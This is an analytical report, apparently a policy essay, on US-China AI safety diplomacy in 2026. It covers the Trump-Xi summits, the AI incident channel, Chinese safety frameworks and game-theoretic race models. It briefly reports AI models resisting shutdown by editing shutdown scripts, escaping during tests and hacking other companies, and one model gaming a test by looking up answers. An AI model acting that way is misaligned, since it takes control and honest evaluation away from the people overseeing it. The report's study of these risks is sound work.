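Chinese officials call American warnings fear-mongering, but they also worry about AI at home. In September 2026, in the week after Amodei's essay, Trump called fears of extinction a "hoax" and China published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that the new edition covers autonomous agents, cyber threats from the most advanced models, and recursive self-improvement. Gabriel Wagner, who follows Chinese policy at Concordia AI, saw more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume.

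The new edition explicitly adds the risk of losing control, according to Thorbecke. The 2025 edition had used the phrase for a different fear, that dangerous knowledge would spread to people who misuse it. Carnegie Endowment quotes that edition's warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons.

Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) explains that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of "loss of control" and generally uses the term for any failure to achieve whatever counts as control. The framework's new section on recursive self-improvement is therefore better evidence than the term itself that Beijing has the same danger in mind as Amodei. However, the framework is guidance, and developers can ignore it without breaking the law.

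The state security minister called for a system to manage AI security risks. His ministry's article on the OpenAI escape suggests that he was thinking of loss of control, not only of spies and leaks. His call places no duty on developers until the government sets up such a system.

China launched its AI Safety and Development Association on the sidelines of a summit in Paris in February 2025 and presented it as the country's version of an AI safety institute. In *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that the association focuses on catastrophic risks, including AI systems escaping human control. But it sets no binding requirements and showed few signs of testing models as the American and British institutes do. The researchers suspected that the Communist Party supported it largely because China wants to take part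 in international discussions.

Many observers expected the party leadership's 2024 call for an AI safety system to produce a body that would test Chinese models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the association as more of an engagement platform than a supervision system.

Some of the association's members, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do test models. In February 2026 CAICT extended its safety benchmark to cover deception and loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Thorbecke also mentions a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University that tested five leading open-weight models and found that the first ingredients of a loss of control were already present and measurable.

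China's binding rules mostly concern risks other than loss of control. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) praised its legal requirements for labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. China has also kept a register of algorithms since 2022. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment said that in 2026 regulators shifted their focus from the content AI produces to the actions it takes, which would bring the rules closer to addressing loss of control. Officials have since announced plans for legislation on the whole life cycle of AI, which could include binding requirements for developers on loss of control.

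The government also promotes AI heavily. Its latest Five-Year Plan makes the use of AI a main strategy for development, and local governments attract AI companies with funding and cheaper rent. Lian Jye Su of the research company Omdia thought Beijing's central control over infrastructure and business might help it respond to a disaster better than Washington could. Wang cautioned that neither government seemed ready for a real loss of control.

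### How far the evidence supports each charge

The American charge of weak safeguards is well supported for DeepSeek, because Concordia found the same weakness as CAISI while working for DeepSeek. The charge is less convincing against Chinese developers in general, because Z.ai's models resisted attacks better in CAISI's tests and DeepSeek's have improved.

Concordia's five areas did not include political censorship, but China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a simple test for it in models from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The researchers asked the models in English for programmes that help preserve Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 gave stock statements and named no programmes. The sample test questions for a Chinese safety standard treat such efforts as "undermining national unity", so a refusal counts as safe behaviour under that standard.

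This supports the charges of censorship and state direction but weakens the charge of carelessness. Both companies seem to have worked carefully on the refusals their government wants, while DeepSeek left its model easy to jailbreak for cyberattacks. The index's reviewers thought the Chinese companies' grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation, and that leaving the most serious risks entirely to the government amounted to "complete passivity".

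The idea that Chinese models are more likely to escape control has little support. DeepSeek's models interfere with shutdown scripts, but they have limited ability to copy themselves or act covertly. According to Blanco, V4.1 Flash-1017 behaved much like its American counterparts.

American critics support much of what Beijing says about racing. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". By setting this condition, the companies come close to admitting that they are in a race, though not necessarily with Chinese competitors.

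The institute also faulted OpenAI for letting its leaders overrule its safety advisers, and Meta for enforcing an agreement that stops people from criticising the company. It found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

Thorbecke writes that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly worried that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. Some members of Congress, including Casar and Sanders, had already demanded explanations, regulation or a pause after the escapes during testing.

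None of this shows that Chinese developers are more careful. The index's reviewers could criticise Anthropic for weakening its safety framework because Anthropic had published one, which Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not done.

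## What the leaders agreed at three meetings in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They discussed AI each time, although officials on both sides spent the year accusing the other country of carelessness or containment. By early December, the talks had produced little beyond an agreement to keep talking, an AI incident channel with no published rules, and some understandings that only the Americans had described.

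### The experts who went first

Three American specialists visited Shanghai and Beijing in late April, about two weeks before Trump's visit. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes their trip for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation. The three did not represent their government, though Steven Kelly had worked on cybersecurity at the White House and Mark Beall on AI strategy at the Pentagon. Karson Elmgren had co-written the 2025 study of China's AI Safety and Development Association.

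They had come to talk about loss of control. Beall drew on Western and Confucian thought to argue for restraint. Elmgren explained how people might supervise systems too complex to check by hand, using several layers of monitoring, research into how models work internally, and other AI systems as overseers. Kelly presented a version of "indications and warning", a method that intelligence agencies have used for decades. Analysts decide in advance which small signs would come before a crisis, then watch for them. One sign for AI might be a model editing the script meant to shut it down, as Fangcun later saw a DeepSeek model do.

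The three spoke at forums at Fudan University and in Beijing, and met privately with researchers, officials and company representatives. They concluded that the two countries had a basis for structured dialogue. These events are good evidence that Chinese institutions would host Americans who wanted to talk openly about loss of control. They are weaker evidence of what the Chinese participants thought, because Kelly and colleagues quote none of them and all three went to promote this kind of dialogue.

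### Beijing in May

China was first to announce an agreement on AI after the Beijing summit. On 19 May, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date or agenda for the dialogue.

The Americans emphasized it much less. The White House promised in the title of its *Fact Sheet: President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) to deliver for American workers, farmers and industry. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* that the US government still had not issued a statement to match Guo's about a week after the summit. Trump's remarks to reporters on the flight home suggested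 that the two sides had said little about AI beyond working together on safety standards. His trade representative said they had not discussed chip export controls.

Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found the same difference across the whole summit. Liu wrote that Washington "came away advertising deals" and Beijing "came away advertising a doctrine", a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu thought the ambiguity was useful to both governments. An AI dialogue fits the doctrine well, which may be why Beijing was keener to announce the dialogue.

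Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did describe a purpose for the talks. He said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices so that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models" (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). This concern is about misuse and theft rather than loss of control. Taken literally, the goal would be very hard for China to meet, because most leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models, including criminals and terrorists.

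In a July commentary published by the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander argued that American negotiators should not press China to give up open-weight models, because China would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. Washington was also encouraging American open models at the time. They thought the two countries could still study how to make such models safer.

People who supported the dialogue wanted different things from it. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hoped for agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wanted a mechanism for managing crises, with red lines on subjects such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, biosecurity and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both goals were too ambitious. They proposed regular meetings at which technical experts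 from each government would explain how they test models and reduce risks, without either side having to give anything up.

Their model was the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. As they saw it, both governments already wanted this and only had to negotiate when and how to say so. An exchange of such statements is easier to start because neither side has to verify what the other does. For the same reason, it cannot make a developer do anything its own government would not have required anyway.

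### Washington in September

The second summit came ten days after Beijing replied to Amodei's call for a slowdown. Bessent had said earlier that month that nothing else would matter if China won in AI. But when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, he focused on setting up a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Xinhua, 2026) described that weekend's economic and trade consultations as candid, in-depth and constructive.

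On 24 September, the day he met Xi, Trump said he did not expect the summit to put guardrails on AI. He wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

In his opening remarks that day, however, Xi said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to ensure that AI's development "is always under human control", as ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported. But Trump may have been partly right about China's position, because Xi stated an aim and did not ask for a particular rule, at least in the remarks ABC News quoted.

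This time both governments published the outcome, and their wording is nearly identical. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages:

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
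| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Warning system | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

Since both texts refer to the "next" exchange, the two governments apparently counted the September talks as the first.

The obvious difference is what each side calls the technology. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If so, Beijing didn't follow the agreement in its own announcement, which used "artificial intelligence", as did Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). This probably makes no practical difference, since both names refer to AI in general.

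The outcome was close to what MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended, plus one part of Triolo's crisis mechanism. The governments would exchange views and warn each other, but they set no red lines. Neither text explicitly mentions limits on developers, chips, or loss of control.

### What the incident channel leaves open

Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it for, or what each side would have to tell the other. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Bessent had said only that each country should be able to warn the other quickly when its models are involved in a serious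 incident.

The July break-in at Hugging Face shows why such a channel could be useful. If OpenAI's models had broken into a Chinese company instead, officials in Beijing would have seen thousands of hacking actions by an AI system they couldn't identify until OpenAI came forward. They might reasonably have suspected the American government, only months after reports that the Pentagon wanted AI tools to probe Chinese power grids. A quick message saying that a company's test had gone wrong could have prevented a dangerous response.

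But the message would help only if Beijing believed it, and a government that had deliberately launched a cyberattack could also blame a runaway model. To be convincing, Washington might have to hand over records of what the model did, and those records could reveal how an unreleased American model works. The two sides would do better to agree before a crisis on what evidence they will share.

Another difficulty is that governments may not learn of an AI incident until long after it happens. They know where their nuclear weapons are and usually learn quickly if something happens to one, but AI incidents happen inside companies, which may not notice them. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so no promise between governments could have produced a warning before then. A useful channel would need domestic rules that require companies to search for incidents and report them.

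The phrase "its models" is hard to apply to open-weight models. The attacker who broke into South Korean banks in the autumn reportedly used a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek could not have seen what someone did with a downloaded copy, so China would have had no warning to give. The channel suits closed American models better than the open ones that Chinese developers mostly release.

Kimi K3, by contrast, harmed nobody when it looked up answers on GitHub, so neither government would need to call the other urgently. Testers in both countries would still benefit from knowing that a model had learned to do this. Such minor incidents belong in the regular dialogue, where experts can compare them without implying a crisis.

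The September texts, as published, created a means of reporting but did not require either country to use it. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was more exact. It required each country to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war.

The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It is unclear which channel they would use if a runaway AI agent entered a military network.

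### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent explained the American aims more fully on 10 November, at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the coming Shenzhen meeting to advance the new dialogue, which would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

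He also expected the two sides to compare how they evaluate and test advanced models before releasing them, and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command". This agenda was much broader than in May, when he talked about keeping models away from non-state actors. The summer's test escapes happened in between and may explain the change, though the article does not include this explanation. He added that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

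The two countries could usefully exchange testing methods without giving away their best models. American testers could describe Anthropic's deliberately misconfigured exercise, for example, and Chinese testers could explain how Fangcun and Concordia measured resistance to shutdown. Each side could then run the other's test at home. Tests of hacking ability would be harder to share, because they may contain working methods of attack.

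However, Washington would have to be more open than it had been about its own framework for testing new models, since it would be odd to explain the framework to Beijing but not to Americans. China has a similar problem with CAICT's mostly anonymous test results.

China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that he called for cooperation in trade, technology and culture and for careful handling of differences. The report does not quote him on testing or incident warnings, so it does not show whether Beijing had accepted Bessent's agenda.

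### Shenzhen in November

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies can rent in data centres abroad. The meeting went ahead on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It lasted about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), and also covered trade, farm purchases and Iran.

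Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's view and does not report Trump's answer. The only new agreement it records is to draw up an action plan for the "constructive" relationship announced in May.

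BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) traces the phrase "minimum guardrails" to an interview Trump gave to the American broadcaster NBC. He said that both leaders had a strong interest in the subject and that "we think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition".

Xinhua's account does not include the phrase or mention guardrails at all. The phrase is best understood as Trump's description of a conversation, and since the guardrails are undefined, nobody is obliged to do anything. It was still a change for Trump, who eight weeks earlier had ruled out guardrails and wanted to leave AI exactly where it was.

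Trump also limited what he might mean by it. BigGo Finance reported that he said the same day that he opposed strong regulations meant to control and suppress SI and would not allow them. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control.

The two positions differ but do not quite contradict each other, because Xi described a goal and Trump rejected one way of reaching it. Trump could agree that people should stay in control and still leave the methods to companies. Bessent had used language very similar to Xi's nine days earlier. Although Xi's words suggest more willingness to regulate, his readout contains no rule that would bind a Chinese developer.

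### Humans in military decisions

The most specific claim about Shenzhen came from Bessent after he returned to Washington. On 20 November he told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on keeping humans in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of what this meant:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
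- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first wording covers every military decision, while the other two cover only major actions. The third would let a drone choose targets without human involvement as long as a person had helped to launch the operation, but the first would require human involvement in choosing each target. "Involved" is also vague, because it could describe an officer who studies each decision or one who approves a long list at the start of the day.

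Under the broad version, Trump would have promised Xi something close to the limit on autonomous weapons that his own Defense Secretary had refused to grant Anthropic in February. Bessent therefore more likely meant one of the narrower versions.

China probably did not object to the principle, since its Defence Ministry spokesperson had said in September that weapons should remain under human control. But Xinhua does not mention a military agreement in Shenzhen, so this understanding is less certain than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons, which both governments published. It is also hard to hold either government to an oral understanding that only one of them describes.

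### Whether the dialogue met in November

Both governments had promised another exchange on AI by the end of November. On 17 November EconoTimes still described it as due. The presidents discussed AI two days later, but neither Xinhua's readout nor Bessent's remarks to CNBC mention a separate session of the dialogue. There is no public record of one later that month.

Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may have decided that the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen was enough. The second possibility would not be very surprising, because Bessent had presented the Shenzhen meeting as a way to advance the dialogue. But an hour-long meeting between two presidents with a long agenda is a poor substitute for a day of talks between people who test models.

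Who attends the talks also matters. MacCarthy and Schonander blamed the disappointing Geneva talks of 2024 partly on the United States sending technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade and politics. In July they worried that this could happen again, because China was rumoured to be considering Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's top leaders, as its representative. By autumn the Americans were also relying on a politician, Bessent, who runs the Treasury and handles trade talks. Senior politicians can make promises that technical experts can't, but they are unlikely to spot a flaw in a shutdown test.

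### Talking from a position of strength

Bessent, the American most involved in the talks, also blamed China. In his CNBC interview he said that American AI companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. He insisted in the same interview that the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition".

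He evidently saw no contradiction between the two, and there need not be one, because a country can want better technology than its rival and also want the rival's generals to make their own decisions. McGuire similarly favoured tighter export controls while supporting talks on AI safety.

Asia Times reported over the summer that some Chinese commentators held the opposite view, that Washington had asked for talks on AI because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at its July conference in Shanghai. They also expected Washington to tighten its controls further, which it did in November.

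People on both sides could say their own country entered the talks from a position of strength, which makes talking look less like a concession. Kelly and colleagues made a related point to American readers in May, when they called common cause with China a strategic choice rather than a concession.

But confidence in a lead is an unreliable basis for cooperation on safety. If American officials support talks because their country is ahead, they may lose interest as the lead shrinks, just when nervous developers are most likely to skip tests. CSIS already measured the American lead in months. An incident channel is useful whichever country is ahead, because a runaway model could attack either country's computers with equal ease.

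### Hopeful and sceptical views

Hopeful analysts mostly valued regular talks between the two governments. In May, analysts at Fudan University wrote that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI were promising, and that the Beijing summit had put the subject into a more pragmatic framework. After the September summit, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms might make the relationship's stability "more durable and institutionalized".

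On 1 October China Economic Net, a Chinese state news site, proposed that the dialogue cover the limits of AI's uses, safe and controllable systems, malicious use, and how to handle sudden incidents. Its commentary also used the September agreement to criticise technological and trade barriers, an old complaint among Beijing's supporters, but it did not make the safety work depend on removing them. Two weeks earlier, Global Times had said that the countries could not cooperate on a slowdown while America contained China.

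Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, was more doubtful. She told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that it was easier to make progress on farm trade than on AI or chips. So leaders who want quick results might give AI less attention.

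After the May summit, CSIS objected that both governments want the best commercial models but fear what those models could do, and that neither had worked out how to manage this tension at home, let alone with a rival. The criticism was still fair in November, because the channel depends on companies that may not report their accidents, and the exchange on testing depends on governments that publish little about their own tests.

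Kreps's objection is strongest against a plan like Amodei's, which would require both countries to slow down. It is much weaker against an exchange of test methods or a warning about a runaway agent, because neither would make a country fall behind in the race. Competition would not be a good reason for the two governments to fail at even these steps.

Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A list of reportable incidents, or the name of an office that would respond to warnings, would be better evidence of progress there than another statement about human control.

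## How mutual blame affects concern about losing control of AI

By the end of 2026, officials in both countries were calling for human control of AI while blaming each other for making it dangerous. This blame could displace concern about losing control of AI or help sustain it, and the seven cases contain some evidence for both.

| Case | Who accuses whom | Danger alleged | Evidence | Loss of control named? | Remedy proposed | Rival's reply |
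|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of DeepSeek | US Commerce Department, of a Chinese developer | Hijacking, misuse, censorship | Government tests | No | Rely on American AI | None known |
| House inquiries | Two Republican chairmen, of Chinese developers and Beijing | Dependence, copying, hidden flaws | Company records, agency findings | No | Procurement bans, American open models | Politics, and fear of losing hegemony |
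| American racing | Chinese ministries and state media, of Washington and US companies | Haste, hegemony, military AI | American statements and disclosures | Sometimes | American restraint, shared governance | None direct |
| Test escapes | A US start-up, of Kimi K3; Chinese state bodies, of US companies | Models exceeding their limits | Incident reports | Sometimes | Guardrails, audits or a pause | Moonshot declined to comment; Trump said China has "virtually no controls" |
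| Call for a slowdown | Amodei, of the whole industry and of Beijing | AI outrunning control, a Chinese lead | Recent accidents, speed of progress | Yes | Slower development, chip controls | "Fearmongering" and a "Cold War playbook" |
| Critics at home | Testers and reviewers, mostly of their own country's companies | Resistance to shutdown, weak safeguards, dropped pledges | Tests, company documents | Yes | Guardrails, disclosure | Not applicable |
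| Leaders' meetings | Bessent, of Chinese models | Cyberattacks, AI incidents, autonomous weapons | None published | Only as "human control" | Dialogue, incident channel | Xi also asked for human control |

People named loss of control most plainly when talking about their own country's AI. Amodei started from American accidents, and Fangcun and Concordia tested Chinese models in China. CAISI and the House chairmen, who examined Chinese models from Washington, did not name it. The main exceptions were on the Chinese side, where Jiang Bin and some state media raised the danger when they criticised American AI.

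Each side also uses the evidence available to it, with Americans relying on China's open models and the Chinese relying on American companies' disclosures. Most of the remedies each side proposes apply to the other. Amodei is a partial exception, since he also opened his own company to outside evaluators.

Seven prominent cases can't establish how common any of this is, but they are enough to check four guesses about what the blame does.

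### Beating the rival as a safety measure

If the danger is a careless rival, staying ahead of that rival looks like a way to keep everyone safe. Lutnick, Trump and Bessent all argued roughly this.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the argument is attractive. Suppose one developer will be the first to build a very powerful AI, and only that developer's carelessness determines the risk of disaster for everyone. If my side has a chance $p$ of being first, my own risk is $a$ and my rival's is $b$, the total risk is

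$$R = pa + (1 - p)b$$

Now suppose each side puts its own risk at 2 per cent and its rival's at 20 per cent.

| Situation | Chance of being first | Own risk | Rival's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before racing, as each side sees it | 50% | 2% | 20% | 11% |
| After racing, as each side expects it | 70% | 2% | 20% | 7.4% |
| Before racing, if both are equally careless | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
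| After both hurry, if haste makes both more careless | 50% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Each government thinks that by speeding up it can cut the total risk of losing control of AI by a third. But they can't both have a 70 per cent chance of being first, and if both speed up equally, the odds stay even. They also can't both be right about which side is careless. If the true risk is 10 per cent on each side and haste raises it to 15, the race makes everybody less safe, though each government can still believe that it acted responsibly.

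The argument is sometimes right, though. If one side really has a risk of 2 per cent and its rival 20, racing to a 70 per cent chance of winning reduces the total risk unless haste pushes the careful side's own risk above about 7.1 per cent, where $0.7a + 0.3 \times 20 = 11$. Its own risk could therefore more than triple and the total would still fall.

That result depends on the rival not reacting. If the pressure makes the rival hurry too and raises its risk to 25 per cent, the limit falls from 7.1 to 5 per cent. If the rival keeps up completely, so that the odds return to 50 per cent, any haste makes things worse. So an official who recommends racing needs to be right about both the rival's carelessness and its response.

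### What the race model adds

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled how much safety developers would choose in such a race. Each of $n$ teams has an ability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$, so only the winner's precautions affect the risk, as in the example.

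A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at $1 - e$. The number $e$ is enmity. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows how able any team is, including their own, each team settles on

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or on complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams with $\mu = 1$:

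| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own ability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 42% |

Less enmity makes the race safer in every row of the table. The race is more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities than when they know neither, because a team takes more risks once it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind.

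When every team's ability is public, the leading team's safety level in the model is $\Delta / e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second team and $e$ is the enmity between teams. This supports Amodei's argument that a lead leaves room for caution, but it also means that halving the enmity raises safety as much as doubling the lead. The model also assumes that the leader is careful because it fears a disaster, and a president who calls fears of extinction a hoax may not have that fear.

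Armstrong and colleagues don't consider teams that are wrong about how careless their rivals are, but we can add this. A team with safety level $s$ that believes its rival's is $s'$ gains

$$s - (1 - e)s'$$

by winning instead of losing. With no enmity and equal safety, the gain is zero and there is no reason to race. With the beliefs from the example, $s = 0.98$ and $s' = 0.80$, the gain is 0.18 even if $e = 0$. Believing that a rival is careless therefore has much the same effect as disliking it.

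Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a large enough danger would not stop the race by itself, contrary to what some people hope. A global disaster would hurt the winner and the loser equally, so the harm cancels out when each player decides whether to wait. In Tan's model, a larger disaster even widens the range of conditions in which players deploy AI at an expected loss, and smaller accidents, or "warning shots", don't slow them either.

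The result depends on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything. Tan, who models a race already under way, contrasts this result with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the choice to start racing. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. The summer's test escapes only partly fit Tan's prediction. They helped persuade Amodei to ask for a slowdown, but no company or government is known to have slowed down because of them.

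### How people behave in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a race game. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the risk that a player who won or tied the race would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The game ran for at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round, so players didn't know when it would end.

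Players facing a maximum danger of 90 per cent chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60, although the researchers had expected more danger to make people more careful. A player's general taste for risk didn't predict the choices either. But seeing the other player make an unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds of making one in the next round, and players who had fallen behind took more risks than those who were ahead.

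These patterns come from exploratory analysis done after both planned hypotheses had failed, so they need to be replicated. The setback in the game also hurt only the player who caused it, whereas losing control of AI would hurt others too. Still, if people copy an opponent's unsafe behaviour, as the experiment suggests they might, then persuading them that the opponent is behaving unsafely could lead them to do the same, whether or not the accusation is true.

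### Race talk and its uses

American companies have used the race with China as an argument against regulation since at least 2018. That year, according to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting areas such as facial recognition could leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and finds that the arms race argument is used against regulation in both countries.

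Critics of talk about a US-China AI race fear that the talk will cause one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that the US-China race began as a fiction promoted mostly in the West, and that the actual race to human-level AI is among American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story is widely believed. By 2026 the word "fiction" was too strong, since Chinese state media and at least one DeepSeek researcher were describing a race. Their statements don't show whether American talk caused China to race, since commercial success and better models would also encourage racing.

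Messages about an AI race may also persuade the public less than politicians assume. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) describes a randomised experiment in which Americans first read that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read a short article quoting either a White House security official on staying ahead of China, Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, or Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Only Musk's warning made a clear difference, cutting agreement with more investment in military AI by 27 per cent.

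But everyone in the experiment, including those who read no article, had just heard that a race was under way. GovAI therefore compared different messages about a race and couldn't measure the effect of simply hearing about one.

More recent polls show that Americans dislike the idea of China leading in AI but don't necessarily want to drop safety rules. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported that 72 per cent rated their concern about China leading in AI at 6 or more out of 10. Concern didn't vary with knowledge of AI, so RAND concluded that it came from views of China in general. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that most voters, when forced to choose, preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Officials often propose beating China as a remedy, but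 the public hasn't clearly accepted it as a substitute for regulation.

The government hasn't always accepted it either, as it showed in June 2026 by making Anthropic withdraw its best models.

### Misuse and censorship in place of loss of control

The American charges are mostly about misuse, censorship and dependence, so the tests focus on those too. CAISI didn't test whether DeepSeek's models resist shutdown. As a result, American officials warned about DeepSeek for a year without the finding most relevant to loss of control, which came later from Fangcun and Concordia.

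China has a similar problem. Beijing has shown that it can hold back a model until the model passes a test, but it has used this power mainly to control content. The Carnegie Endowment describes rules that took effect in 2023 and require developers to ask a model thousands of questions about sensitive political and social topics before release. The model must answer at least 90 per cent of them "correctly". Some companies waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses.

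It is harder to show that mutual blame caused either gap. China's content rules come from its domestic politics and would exist without any dispute with the United States. A US agency with no interest in China might well have started with the same tests, because misuse is already happening and is easier to demonstrate than loss of control.

Blame and concern about losing control of AI both grew during 2026, which also counts against the idea that blame displaces concern. Beijing added loss of control to its safety framework in the same week that it complained of fearmongering, and Bessent's aims for the talks expanded to include human control.

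So the effect is probably limited to the accusations themselves. Accusers tend to emphasise how a rival differs from them, and Chinese models differ from American ones in their censorship rather than in a tendency to resist shutdown.

### Warnings that sound like tactics

Amodei's essay is the clearest example of one side treating the other's warning as a tactic. Global Times agreed that AI could escape human control but still saw the essay as a plan to contain China.

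Some Americans also respond to concern about AI by pointing to the threat from other countries. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the risk of human extinction from AI with two Chinese academics, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng. According to Transformer, the head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said US lawmakers who call for more regulation were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign. Bessent wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting a country other than the United States set the global standard.

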